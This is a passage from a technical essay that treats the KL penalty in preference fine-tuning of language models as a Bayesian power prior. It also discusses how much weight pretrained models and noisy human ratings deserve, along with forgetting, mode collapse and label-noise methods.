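
Setting a = t = β recovers the usual solution. Setting t = 1 gives ρ(y)^a × exp(r(y)), which has the form of a power prior with a0 = a.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) published the objective with separate weights, and its solution, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They describe *a* as the strength of the reference model as a prior. They do not mention power priors, but the match follows from their formula.

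It also clarifies what the ordinary β does. The usual solution is the same as

( ρ(y)^β × exp(r(y)) )^(1/β)

up to rescaling. This is a power prior with a0 = β, with the whole result then raised to the power 1/β. That last step keeps the answers in the same order but, when β is below 1, widens the gaps between them. So β does discount the reference model when it comes to deciding which answer is most probable, while also making the finished model more certain of that answer. Unlike a0, β can also exceed 1. The threshold of about 2.5 in the Vanuatu example amounts to counting the reference model two and a half times.

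Slocum and colleagues object to this extra certainty. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model finds them equally probable. At β = 0.1, the best model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With t = 1, it would reproduce the 80–20 split. The variety is lost because a small β reduces the weight on entropy along with the weight on the reference model. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, but removing it would make the best model's answers even less varied.

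Slocum and colleagues tested the split by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on human preference pairs. They fixed a at 0.1 and varied t from 0.1 (ordinary DPO) to 1.1 (close to a power prior with a0 = 0.1). Answers became more varied as t rose, but their quality eventually fell, and the best results lay between ordinary DPO and t = 1. The researchers suggest that noisy ratings may be one reason. Raters of this dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and a model that matches the proportions of their votes also reproduces their mistakes, whereas a sharper model, trained with a lower t, behaves more like a majority vote.

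In another experiment, they measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, including a set about common misconceptions. DPO made the model less calibrated than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Raising t above a soon made it better calibrated than the supervised fine-tuned model, at similar accuracy. DPO's overconfidence therefore came at least partly from the low weight on entropy, and a developer can reduce that overconfidence without collecting better ratings.

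In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) also gave the starting model an exponent separate from β, here to shift more probability to the answers it already rated most likely. They trained on mathematics problems and found that lower values of β, which give the reward more weight, produced better and more stable results. A program checked the final answers against known solutions, so the reward was far more reliable than human ratings usually are.

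### When the raters' choice wins

The solution gives an exact condition for the ratings to overturn the reference model on a conflict pair. Let s be the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between them is log(s / (1 − s)). Substituting it into the solution gives Theorem 3.1 of Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*:

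π*(A) / π*(B) = ( ρ(A) / ρ(B) ) × ( s / (1 − s) )^(1/β)

Taking logarithms, the new log-odds are the reference margin plus log(s / (1 − s)) / β. When a majority prefers A but the margin is negative, the finished model will favour A only if

β < log( s / (1 − s) ) / |reference margin|

Suppose the reference margin is −3, meaning the reference model assigns the rejected answer about 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and 70% of raters chose the preferred answer. Then log(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85, and the threshold for β is 0.85/3, or about 0.28. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which is below the threshold, and 0.5 for summarising, which is above it.

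The table shows the probability that the best model gives to the raters' choice, counting only these two answers. The reference model gave it 4.7%. The last column uses the split objective with t = 1.

| β, or a0 for the power prior | KL penalty | Power prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 63% |
| 0.282 (threshold) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Both methods switch to the raters' choice at the same setting. As the setting approaches zero, the KL column rises to 100% while the power prior column rises only to 70%, the share of raters who preferred that answer.

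The threshold depends heavily on how much the raters agree. With the same margin, it drops to 0.07 if only 55% prefer the answer and rises to 0.73 if 90% do. Chen, Malladi and colleagues applied the formula to a dataset in which several people had rated each pair. A perfectly trained version of one of Google's Gemma models would have agreed with the majority on 67% to 100% of pairs, depending on β.

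The theorem assumes that training is perfect, that the model is flexible enough to represent the solution, and that s is the true share across all possible raters. Most datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's verdict for each comparison. Treating a single vote as s = 1 would make the odds infinite, so the trained model would favor that rater's choice at any β and any reference margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against this and say that s needs a better estimate when there is only one vote.

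DPO faces the same problem, because its loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the odds grow. What matters then is how far training gets. They prove that the model ranks the preferred answer first only once the loss on that pair is at or below

log( 1 + exp(β × reference margin) )

Every pair starts with a DPO loss of log 2, or about 0.69. With a margin of −3, the loss has to fall to 0.55 at β = 0.1, or to 0.20 at β = 0.5, before the model stops favoring the rejected response. In the reported experiments, DPO lowered the loss that far on few conflict pairs before it began to overfit.

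They also tried a version of DPO that multiplies the reference margin by a factor γ, from 0 to 2. Its exact solution has log-odds of γ × margin + log(s / (1 − s)) / β, so lowering γ discounts the reference model without changing the weight on the ratings. In the example with β = 0.5, halving the reference model's weight would give the raters' choice a narrow lead, at 55%.

### Where the analogy strains

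The prior in a clinical trial comes from a known number of patients, but a language model has no comparable sample size because the few training tokens that bear on any one question often repeat each other. For a single pair, we can roughly convert the reference margin into votes. If raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, each vote shifts the log-odds by 0.85, so a reference margin of −3 offsets a lead of about three and a half votes. The margin differs from pair to pair, so no single figure describes the whole model.

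Theorem 3.1 also leaves out the number of raters and uses only the share, so seven raters out of ten have the same effect as 700 out of 1,000. In Bayesian updating, a prior worth 20 patients matters much less against 400 new patients than against 40. With a fixed β, more ratings make the estimate of the share more precise, but the reference model keeps the same influence over the answer. For the anchor to behave like an ordinary prior, β would have to fall as the number of independent votes on a question grew.

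Setting a0 to 0 removes the earlier trial, but setting β to 0 does not remove the pretrained model, because training still starts from the pretrained weights and usually stops before it has moved very far. Mittal and colleagues note that setting β to 0 is common for tasks with checkable answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL divergence as an implicit penalty. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adds another by limiting how much the model changes at each step. The same paper says that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early, but that the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold for implicit penalties.

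This hidden anchor may explain why the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment stayed mostly readable. At t = 1.1 and a = 0.1, the exact solution raises the reference probabilities to the power 0.09, which makes them nearly equal. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and raters had compared only fluent answers, so this solution could give much of its probability to nonsense. Training probably stopped well short of it.

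Some methods put the prior directly on the model's weights. L2-SP (SP for "starting point") adds a penalty of (λ/2) × Σ (w − w0)², where w0 is the starting value of each weight w. This is equivalent to a normal prior centred on w0 with variance 1/λ. Elastic weight consolidation uses a similar penalty but multiplies each squared difference by the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how precisely the old data determined that weight.

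Elastic weight consolidation is closer to a power prior than the KL penalty is. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of the old data is roughly quadratic, with curvature given by the Fisher information, so raising that likelihood to the power a0 multiplies the elastic weight consolidation penalty by a0. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on a particular answer, so it is hard to predict how a given discount will affect a conflict pair.

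Another difference is that a statistician who thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working reports that posterior probability, whereas a language model usually draws an answer at random from its posterior. One commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum post based on Korbak and colleagues' paper, argued that a model should normally give the answer that looks best, and that staying close to the original text distribution is "more of a hack". If so, only the order of the answers matters, and the extra certainty from a small β does little harm. The post's author replied that closeness to human knowledge might be valuable in itself for a model meant to serve as a knowledge base. The commenter's argument is stronger for questions with one right answer, but for questions on which people reasonably differ, always giving the majority's answer hides the disagreement.

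The most serious difficulty is that ρ(y) is the probability of writing an answer, not a judgement that the answer is good, whereas both trials in a power prior measure the same response rate. The reference model's probability also depends on wording. Suppose it gives Port Vila 90%, spread evenly over 30 phrasings, and Luganville 10%, spread evenly over two. Each Port Vila sentence then has a probability of 3% and each Luganville sentence 5%. A rater who correctly prefers a Port Vila sentence to a Luganville one creates a conflict pair, even though the model favours Port Vila by nine to one.

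Length has a similar effect, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each extra token has a probability of about one half, an answer four or five tokens longer starts with a margin of about −3. This effect reduced accuracy when Mittal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to prefer the answers to which its starting version assigned the highest probability. By the end of training, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems had fallen to 19.6%. When they left the token that ends an answer out of the probability, so that stopping early brought no advantage, accuracy was 60%.

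Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually longer than rejected ones. Averaging the log-probability over tokens corrects for length, but it is unclear how to generate text from the averaged scores. The KL penalty also uses the unaveraged log-probability. A negative margin may therefore mean only that the raters preferred a longer or less common phrasing of something the reference model already favoured.

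## How much to borrow: bias against variance

An earlier trial can give a precise estimate that is wrong for today's patients, while a new trial gives one that is right on average but noisy. Averaging the two removes some of the noise but adds some bias. If we know roughly how large the noise and bias are, we can calculate how much weight to give the earlier estimate.

### Averaging an old estimate with a new one

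Suppose the new estimate is unbiased and has variance v. The old estimate has variance v0 and is wrong by d on average. If the two are independent and the old one gets weight w, the expected squared error of their average is

w² × (v0 + d²) + (1 − w)² × v

which is smallest when

w = v / (v + v0 + d²)

More old data would reduce v0 but leave d² unchanged. The formula is useful when we know roughly how large d is but not its direction, since if we knew both we could subtract it. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version for estimates that may be correlated.

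In the invented trials from earlier, 30 of 100 earlier patients responded and the true rate today is 50%, so d is 20 percentage points. Applying the formula to new trials of three sizes gives the following typical (root mean squared) errors, in percentage points:

| New patients | Best weight on the earlier trial | Error, new trial alone | Error, best weight | Error, full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
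| 10 | 37% | 15.8 | 12.5 | 18.7 |
| 40 | 13% | 7.9 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 1.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The best weight for the earlier trial falls as the new trial grows, but in every row the earlier trial counts as much as about six new patients. That figure is the variance of one new patient's outcome, 0.25, divided by v0 + d². Even an infinitely large earlier trial would count only as much as 6.25 new patients.

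In practice, analysts have to estimate d from the gap between the two estimates. That gap has variance v + v0, so, as Oberst and colleagues point out, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the quantity they want. For a single quantity, no method of combining the estimates beats the new data alone at every size of bias. In one of their simulations, each estimate came from 1,000 observations and had a standard error of about 0.03. Replacing d² in the formula with the squared gap helped when the true bias was below about 0.06. Most of the methods they compared did worst when the bias was between 0.10 and 0.15, large enough to distort the average but still hard to detect.

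With three or more quantities to estimate, some methods always reduce the total squared error, but they don't guarantee an improvement in any particular estimate. A language model answers questions on many subjects, so discounting human feedback could improve its answers overall and still make it worse at naming the capital of Vanuatu.

### A formula for the discounting parameter

For a power prior, the corresponding question is what a0 should be. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives the answer as

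a0 = k / (2 × N0 × D + k)

where k is the number of parameters in the model, N0 is the number of old observations, and D is the KL divergence per observation between the distributions behind the old and new data.

Reznik's aim is to predict the new data well. The analyst predicts each new observation from the old data and the new observations so far, then pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The cost is the average excess over the penalty from predicting with the true distribution. Its unit is the nat, which is the unit of information when logarithms are natural. Leaving out terms that a0 does not affect, the cost is

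−(k/2) × log a0 + a0 × (N0 × D + k/2)

The first term falls as a0 rises, because a sharper prior leaves less to learn from the new data. The second term is the loss from centring that prior in the wrong place. The old parameter values fit each old observation better than the current ones by an average of D in log-likelihood, which adds up to N0 × D. The extra k/2 comes from overfitting. By Wilks' theorem, parameters fitted to a dataset have a higher log-likelihood on that dataset than the true parameters, by an average of k/2. The power prior multiplies the whole old log-likelihood by a0, so it scales both N0 × D and k/2 by the same factor. The best a0 is where a small increase would add as much to the second term as it takes off the first.

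Multiplying a0 by N0 gives the effective sample size E, which satisfies

1/E = 1/N0 + 2D/k

As N0 grows, E approaches k/(2D) but never exceeds it. A D of 0.01 is a small disagreement, roughly the difference between a 43% and a 50% response rate. With that D, k = 1 and N0 = 10,000, a0 is 1/201, or about 0.005, and the old data count for about 50 new observations. With a million old observations, a0 would fall to about 0.00005, and the old data would still count for about 50.

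In the invented trials, D is 0.082, so the best a0 is 0.057 and the earlier trial counts for 5.7 patients. Minimising squared error gives a similar figure, 5.9. Reznik expects squared error to lead to a similar rule with a different constant. But the constant is the same for a single normal mean when old and new observations are equally noisy, because D is then d² divided by twice the variance of one observation.

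Part of this formula is older than Reznik's paper. For normal data with k = 1, it matches the conversion from heterogeneity τ to a0 that Röver and Friede use, if D is τ² divided by the variance of one old observation. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) traces that conversion to a 2006 paper by Chen and Ibrahim, who also extended it to a broad class of regression models and to several earlier datasets. Reznik's contribution is to derive a0 from an explicit criterion for the best value and to express it in terms of D and k.

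The formula is best supported for counts of outcomes in fixed categories. For other smooth models, Reznik relies on an approximation that requires the borrowed sample to be large but much smaller than the new one. In exact calculations for six cases with yes-or-no outcomes, the best a0 was within about 11% of the formula's value.

Reznik also shows that the best a0 stays nearly constant as new observations arrive. Reducing it over time would discount the old data twice, because Bayesian updating already makes them matter less. For the KL penalty's influence to decline in the same way, β would have to halve each time the number of independent votes on a question doubled. All this assumes that the new data come from one fixed distribution. Reznik notes that if people's preferences drift during collection, it is also reasonable to discount the older part of the new data.

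### What a wrong discount costs

Using the old data at full weight instead of the best weight costs an extra

N0 × D − (k/2) × log(1 + 2 × N0 × D / k)

nats. In the example with 10,000 old observations, that is about 97 nats. One of Reznik's exact calculations has 1,000 old observations with a success rate of 30%, followed by 4,096 new ones with a rate of 50%. Full borrowing costs 67.4 nats in total, compared with 3.2 at the best a0. A standard approximation (not in Reznik's table) puts the cost of ignoring the old data at about 3.9. The ideal discount therefore saves less than one nat over no borrowing at all, while full borrowing wastes more than 60.

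Small errors in a0 matter much less. Multiplying the best a0 by c adds

(k/2) × (c − 1 − log c)

nats, which is 0.15k when a0 is twice the best value and 0.10k when it is half. Reznik concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is good enough. That is fair if the estimate is within a factor of three, but a factor of ten is a different matter. An a0 ten times too small costs 0.7k, and one ten times too large costs 3.3k. In the example above, with k = 1, borrowing ten times too much would be worse than ignoring the old data. An analyst who is unsure of D should therefore lean towards too much discounting, and the case for this is stronger in models with many parameters, because the cost grows in proportion to k.

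An analyst could also limit the old data's influence by using only some of it. In the example with 10,000 observations, picking 50 at random and giving them full weight produces the same effective sample size as giving all 10,000 a weight of 0.005. But an average of 50 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as the bias in that example. With all 10,000, the standard error is half a percentage point. Reznik calculates that discounting the whole dataset beats the best subset by up to k/2 nats, and the gain here is almost exactly k/2.

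### Why an estimated a0 never reaches one

Since D is usually unknown, statisticians often use a normalised power prior, which estimates a0 along with the other parameters. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that this method never fully pools two datasets, even when both are very large and agree perfectly. With a flat prior on a0, the posterior for a0 can at best approach a distribution with a mean of 0.6.

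Their example is a pair of trials, each with more than 500 patients, comparing two antibiotics, fidaxomicin and vancomycin, for diarrhoea caused by *C. difficile*. The risk ratios were 1.17 in the earlier trial and 1.16 in the later one, yet the distribution of a0 hardly changed from its flat prior. Pawel and colleagues suggest that two trials provide only two observations for estimating a0, however many patients took part.

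Disagreement between the datasets has a much larger effect than agreement. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved for a broad class of regression models that any fixed difference between the datasets drives the estimated a0 to zero as both grow. Even a difference too small to matter in practice is enough if the samples are large. They also confirmed that perfect agreement does not drive a0 to one, except in the limit of infinitely many parameters, where they suspect overfitting.

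Reznik regards only one of these two results as a fault. When the datasets differ and N0 grows, the best a0 also goes to zero, but the amount borrowed settles at k/(2D), so an a0 near zero need not mean that the old data are wasted. When the datasets come from exactly the same distribution, the best a0 is one, and the normalised power prior loses information because its a0 stays below that.

The collapse follows the formula fairly well. Suppose the old estimate is three standard errors away from a new estimate whose own error is negligible. Pawel and colleagues find that the distribution of a0 then peaks at around 0.1, and Reznik's formula also gives 0.1. But the distribution's average is about 0.3 because of its long upper tail. The method also adjusts a0 only slightly when new data are scarce. In the invented trials, where the best a0 is 0.057, the average was still 0.38 with a flat prior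 and 40 new patients. In small trials, the problem is therefore more likely to be too much borrowing than a collapse.

The failure of a0 to reach one under perfect agreement does little harm. Reznik's formula gives a loss of about 0.06k nats at a0 = 0.6. It is also debatable whether this is a fault, because Reznik's benchmark assumes that the two distributions are known to be identical, whereas an analyst with two similar results knows only that they are similar. Some discount is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. Analysts with outside evidence that the populations match can choose a high fixed a0, or a prior that favours high values, as Pawel and colleagues suggest.

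### When the new data are biased too

All these results treat the new data as unbiased. If raters share a bias, we have to add it to the calculation, which the papers above do not do. Suppose the new estimate is wrong by b on average. The expected squared error becomes

(w × d + (1 − w) × b)² + w² × v0 + (1 − w)² × v

If the two biases are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, their product averages out, and the best weight on the old estimate is

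w = (v + b²) / (v + b² + v0 + d²)

More ratings reduce v but leave b² unchanged. With unlimited data from both sources, w approaches b² / (b² + d²), so the old source should get more than half the weight whenever b is larger than d.

Suppose two analysts estimate a proportion near 50% from 10,000 old observations with a bias of 7 points, as in the earlier example, and from ratings with a bias of 10 points. One analyst assumes that the ratings are unbiased, and the other knows the size of both biases. The table compares their errors, again in percentage points.

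| Ratings | Weight on old data, assuming b = 0 | Error | Best weight on old data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 6.7 | 87% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 33% | 7.8 | 71% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10.0 | 67% | 5.8 |

The first analyst's estimate gets worse as ratings accumulate, because each new batch shifts weight from the less biased source to the more biased one. Ratings are also capped in the same way as old data, so with a bias of 10 points, no number of them can be worth more than 25 unbiased ratings (0.25 / 0.10²).

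The best weighting also depends on the directions of the biases, if we know them. When both sources are wrong in the same direction, averaging cannot make the bias smaller than that of the less biased source, so with plenty of data that source should get all the weight. If the biases are in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and a mixture does better than either source. No value of β would correct an error that is in the same direction in both sources. Pretrained models and raters may well have such errors on common misconceptions, since people who hold a misconception can both write pretraining text and rate answers.

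Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show how severe the cap can be. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination records. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high, while a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 tracked the records well. The paper calculated that in April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a true random sample of fewer than 10 people. For an error of 17 points, the cap used above gives a similar figure of about nine responses (0.25 / 0.17²).

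They could measure the bias because the official records existed. Without such a benchmark, comparing two sources shows only the difference between their biases. Suppose old data put a proportion at 43% and ratings put it at 60%. The truth could be 50%, with biases of −7 and +10 points, or it could be 60%, with all the error in the old data. More ratings of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well.

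Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, prove a related result about combining a single unbiased experiment with many possibly biased studies. If the analyst assumes that the biases average to zero, the extra studies help, and with enough of them the error vanishes. If the analyst instead estimates the average bias from the same data, the extra studies do not change the estimate, but they shrink the calculated uncertainty, so the analyst becomes more confident without having learned anything. Adding calibration studies makes learning possible again. The true effect in these studies is already known, usually to be zero, so any other result measures the bias. The equivalent for raters would be questions with known answers, provided that raters make the same kinds of mistakes on those as on the disputed questions.

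### What this implies for a pretrained model

Developers train modern language models on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), whereas the preference training in *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 pairs. This gap alone does not justify almost always favoring the pretrained model, because once there is a lot of text, its amount drops out of Reznik's formula, leaving k/(2D). If the text gives a biased picture of the right answer, another trillion tokens of the same kind adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a large number of ratings does not justify a weak anchor if the raters share a bias.

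Nobody can yet estimate these quantities for a language model. Suppose the pretraining data amount to 10 trillion observations and D is 0.01. If k is 1, as it might be for one isolated question, the pretraining data are worth about 50 new observations. If k is a billion, they are worth about 50 billion, which is far more than any preference dataset contains. Reznik's approximation no longer applies in that case, because it requires the borrowed sample to be much smaller than the new one. The formula can therefore support either a very weak anchor or a very strong one, depending on k.

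Counting a network's weights does not give k, because many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for such models, replaces k/2 with a learning coefficient that is lower when the data constrain the weights in fewer directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain why the coefficient is hard to estimate in large models. The standard method tries out weights near the trained ones, but its usual settings move each weight by several times that weight's size and change the model's predictions. If researchers restrict the method enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects little beyond their starting assumptions. Ji and colleagues measured a billion-parameter model more carefully, but only one component at a time and on a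 single task, matching brackets.

D is harder still, because it compares two distributions over the same kind of outcome, but how probable an answer is as text and how good it is are different things. D presumably also differs between topics, so a single value could be far too high for questions about capital cities and far too low for medical advice.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the value of pretraining directly in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by asking how much more data a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. They found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data. In Reznik's formula, by contrast, the old data add a fixed number of observations however many new ones there are. One likely reason for the difference is that pretraining gives the model not only provisional answers but also ways of representing language that help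 it learn more from each new example, a benefit that no prior over a fixed set of parameters captures.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found something closer to a cap. He fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five datasets and fitted the loss as

(A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. (Here β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the KL coefficient, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes.) G is the transfer gap, the part of the shortfall that would remain after unlimited pretraining and that only fine-tuning data can reduce. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies set in a fictional universe. The value of pretraining therefore depends heavily on the subject, which is a reason to doubt that one β can suit every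 question.

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) report a more favourable result for pretraining in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*. They studied linear regression with a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, and found conditions under which error falls faster than it could with either dataset alone. This result assumes that both datasets have the same true coefficients, so it leaves out the bias that matters on a conflict pair.

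The weight a model gives to its own prior knowledge is easier to measure within a prompt. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on numerical examples that contradicted what the variable names suggested. As the contradicting examples accumulated, the share of the prediction that came from prior knowledge fell towards zero. In four of the models, the decline was consistent with Bayesian updating. A similar count of contradicting examples could show how strongly a model holds a particular belief, but not how strongly it should. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it does not show how an anchor behaves during training.

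These studies all measure success against the new data, so none of them measures b. Developers do the same when they set β by how well the model predicts held-out ratings. If those ratings have the same bias as the training ratings, this test favours a weak anchor even where the pretrained model is closer to the truth.

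## The case for staying close to the pretrained model

One argument for staying close to the pretrained model is that it reflects trillions of tokens from many authors, while a preference pair usually records one quick choice by one person or AI judge, who may have been swayed by length or tone. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds that some pairs have no real winner because both answers are about equally good or bad. On this view, a rating that contradicts the model is probably a mistake.

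That conclusion depends on how often the model and the labels are each right. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the papers, that 30% of labels are wrong, that the reference model favours the better answer in 80% of pairs, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 38% of pairs, and the model is right in 63% of those. If the model favoured the better answer in only 60% of pairs, it would be right in 39% of the disagreements. For the conclusion to hold, the model has to be more accurate than the raters on the questions at issue.

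Supporters of staying close to the pretrained model also argue that it helps even when every rating is correct. Training on a narrow set of judgements can damage abilities that nobody rated and leave the model producing the same few answers.

### Forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. They then tested all the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models' benchmark scores barely fell from their earlier levels, while the supervised models' scores fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

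Shenfeld and colleagues found that the difference depended on how far each model had moved from the original, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence, this distance predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Changes in the weights predicted it less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. They averaged this divergence over the original model's answers, while the RLHF penalty averages over the new model's. That version predicted forgetting almost as well in the small classifier, with an R² of 0.93.

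Shenfeld and colleagues also tested directly whether staying close to the original network reduces forgetting. They trained a classifier to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally correct. They then used the correct set closest to the original network for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that training methods should be judged partly by "how conservatively they move in KL relative to the base model".

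None of their reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty, though. The results favour small movements without showing that the penalty is a good way to get them. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it isn't, because the usual penalty compares the two models on prompts from the new task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on old ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the reward lost on an old task is at most

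B × √( H × D / 2 )

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. A penalty on new prompts keeps D small only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. When they trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, the usual penalty failed to reduce forgetting and also slowed learning.

Average scores can hide large losses on individual benchmarks. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on a single new domain cut a vision-language model's score on a counting benchmark by up to 67%, while the average over all benchmarks barely changed because other scores rose. Every existing method in the comparison, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, reduced the score on at least one benchmark by 36% or more.

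Their own method feeds random token sequences to the original model, stores a summary of its predictions, and penalises the new model for departing from them. This held the worst loss to between 0.1% and 9.1%. They also prove that random text can protect unrelated abilities, but that protecting abilities close to the training task requires relevant examples. The older remedy is to replay old examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified theory that supervised training on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's probability to zero, but that if a fraction λ of the data is old examples, the probability stays at λ.

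The link between distance and forgetting is less regular than *RL's Razor* suggests. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this link in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. On one dataset, forgetting tended to increase with KL divergence, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither result is firm.

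Forgetting is therefore a good reason to anchor the model on prompts that nobody rated, but a much weaker reason to raise β on a conflict pair. A developer could use one penalty to preserve a model's arithmetic ability and still let the raters decide how it answers questions about Vanuatu.

### Collapse onto a few answers

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built problems with several correct answers that a program can check and tell apart, such as the valid ways to colour a graph. They measured the chance that two correct answers from the same model differ. Reinforcement learning lowered it in 14 of 15 comparisons on a three-billion-parameter model. Before training, that model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and afterwards it did so for as few as 22.

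Commercial models show the same narrowing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem.

The reward in these experiments was always correct and didn't favour one correct answer over another. The collapse happens because the model learns only from the answers it samples. An answer with a small early lead appears more often, so it is reinforced more and appears more often still. A rare answer eventually stops appearing and gets no reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same narrowing in several other areas of reinforcement learning.

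A KL penalty works against this loop. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, the model's answers stayed more varied, but it solved fewer problems within eight attempts. They also tried storing one example of each correct answer the model had found and training on all of them equally. At the same level of variety, this method was more accurate on average, although the penalty gave better accuracy on two kinds of problem where the reference model's answers were already varied. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is capable and can hinder learning when the base model is weak.

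Preserving variety also doesn't require giving the reference model more weight. In the split objective of Slocum and colleagues, a developer can raise the weight on entropy without changing the weight on the reference model.

### Dropping the pairs that are hard to learn

The original claim, that a conflicting rating is probably bad, remains to be examined. The medical methods discount only the older data, but several recent training methods discount the new data, one pair or one token at a time. If the claim is right, these training methods should produce better models.

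*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) presents Selective DPO, which discards the preference pairs with the highest held-out loss. The developer randomly splits the preference data in half, trains a DPO model on each half, and computes each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. After doing this three times, the developer averages each pair's three losses, drops the pairs with the highest averages, and trains a fresh model on the rest, in order from lowest loss to highest.

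Selective DPO, which kept only the easier half of one dataset, raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of that gain came from longer answers, which the judge tends to prefer. After a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. Gao and colleagues had also chosen to keep half the data using the same benchmark's prompts, though with a different judge. But Selective DPO also beat plain DPO on a second benchmark, by 6.6 and 8.2 points. They used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), so a strong penalty can't explain the improvement.

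If the dropped labels were simply wrong, reversing them should have helped, but when Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset, performance fell just as it had before. This rules out that nearly all of those labels were wrong, but many could still have been. If 30% had been wrong, reversing every label would have left 70% wrong. A more selective test gives stronger evidence against mislabeling, because reversing only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model raised the two AlpacaEval win rates by just 0.6 and 0.4 points.

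Gao and colleagues think the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. In their experiments, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Whether a label is wrong shouldn't depend on the model's size, so this pattern fits their explanation better than mislabelling does. Dropping difficult ratings can therefore help even when the raters were right. The pattern also suggests that developers of larger models should discard less data.

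### Estimating which labels are wrong

RE-PO keeps every pair and estimates the probability w that its label is correct:

w = p × η / ( p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η) )

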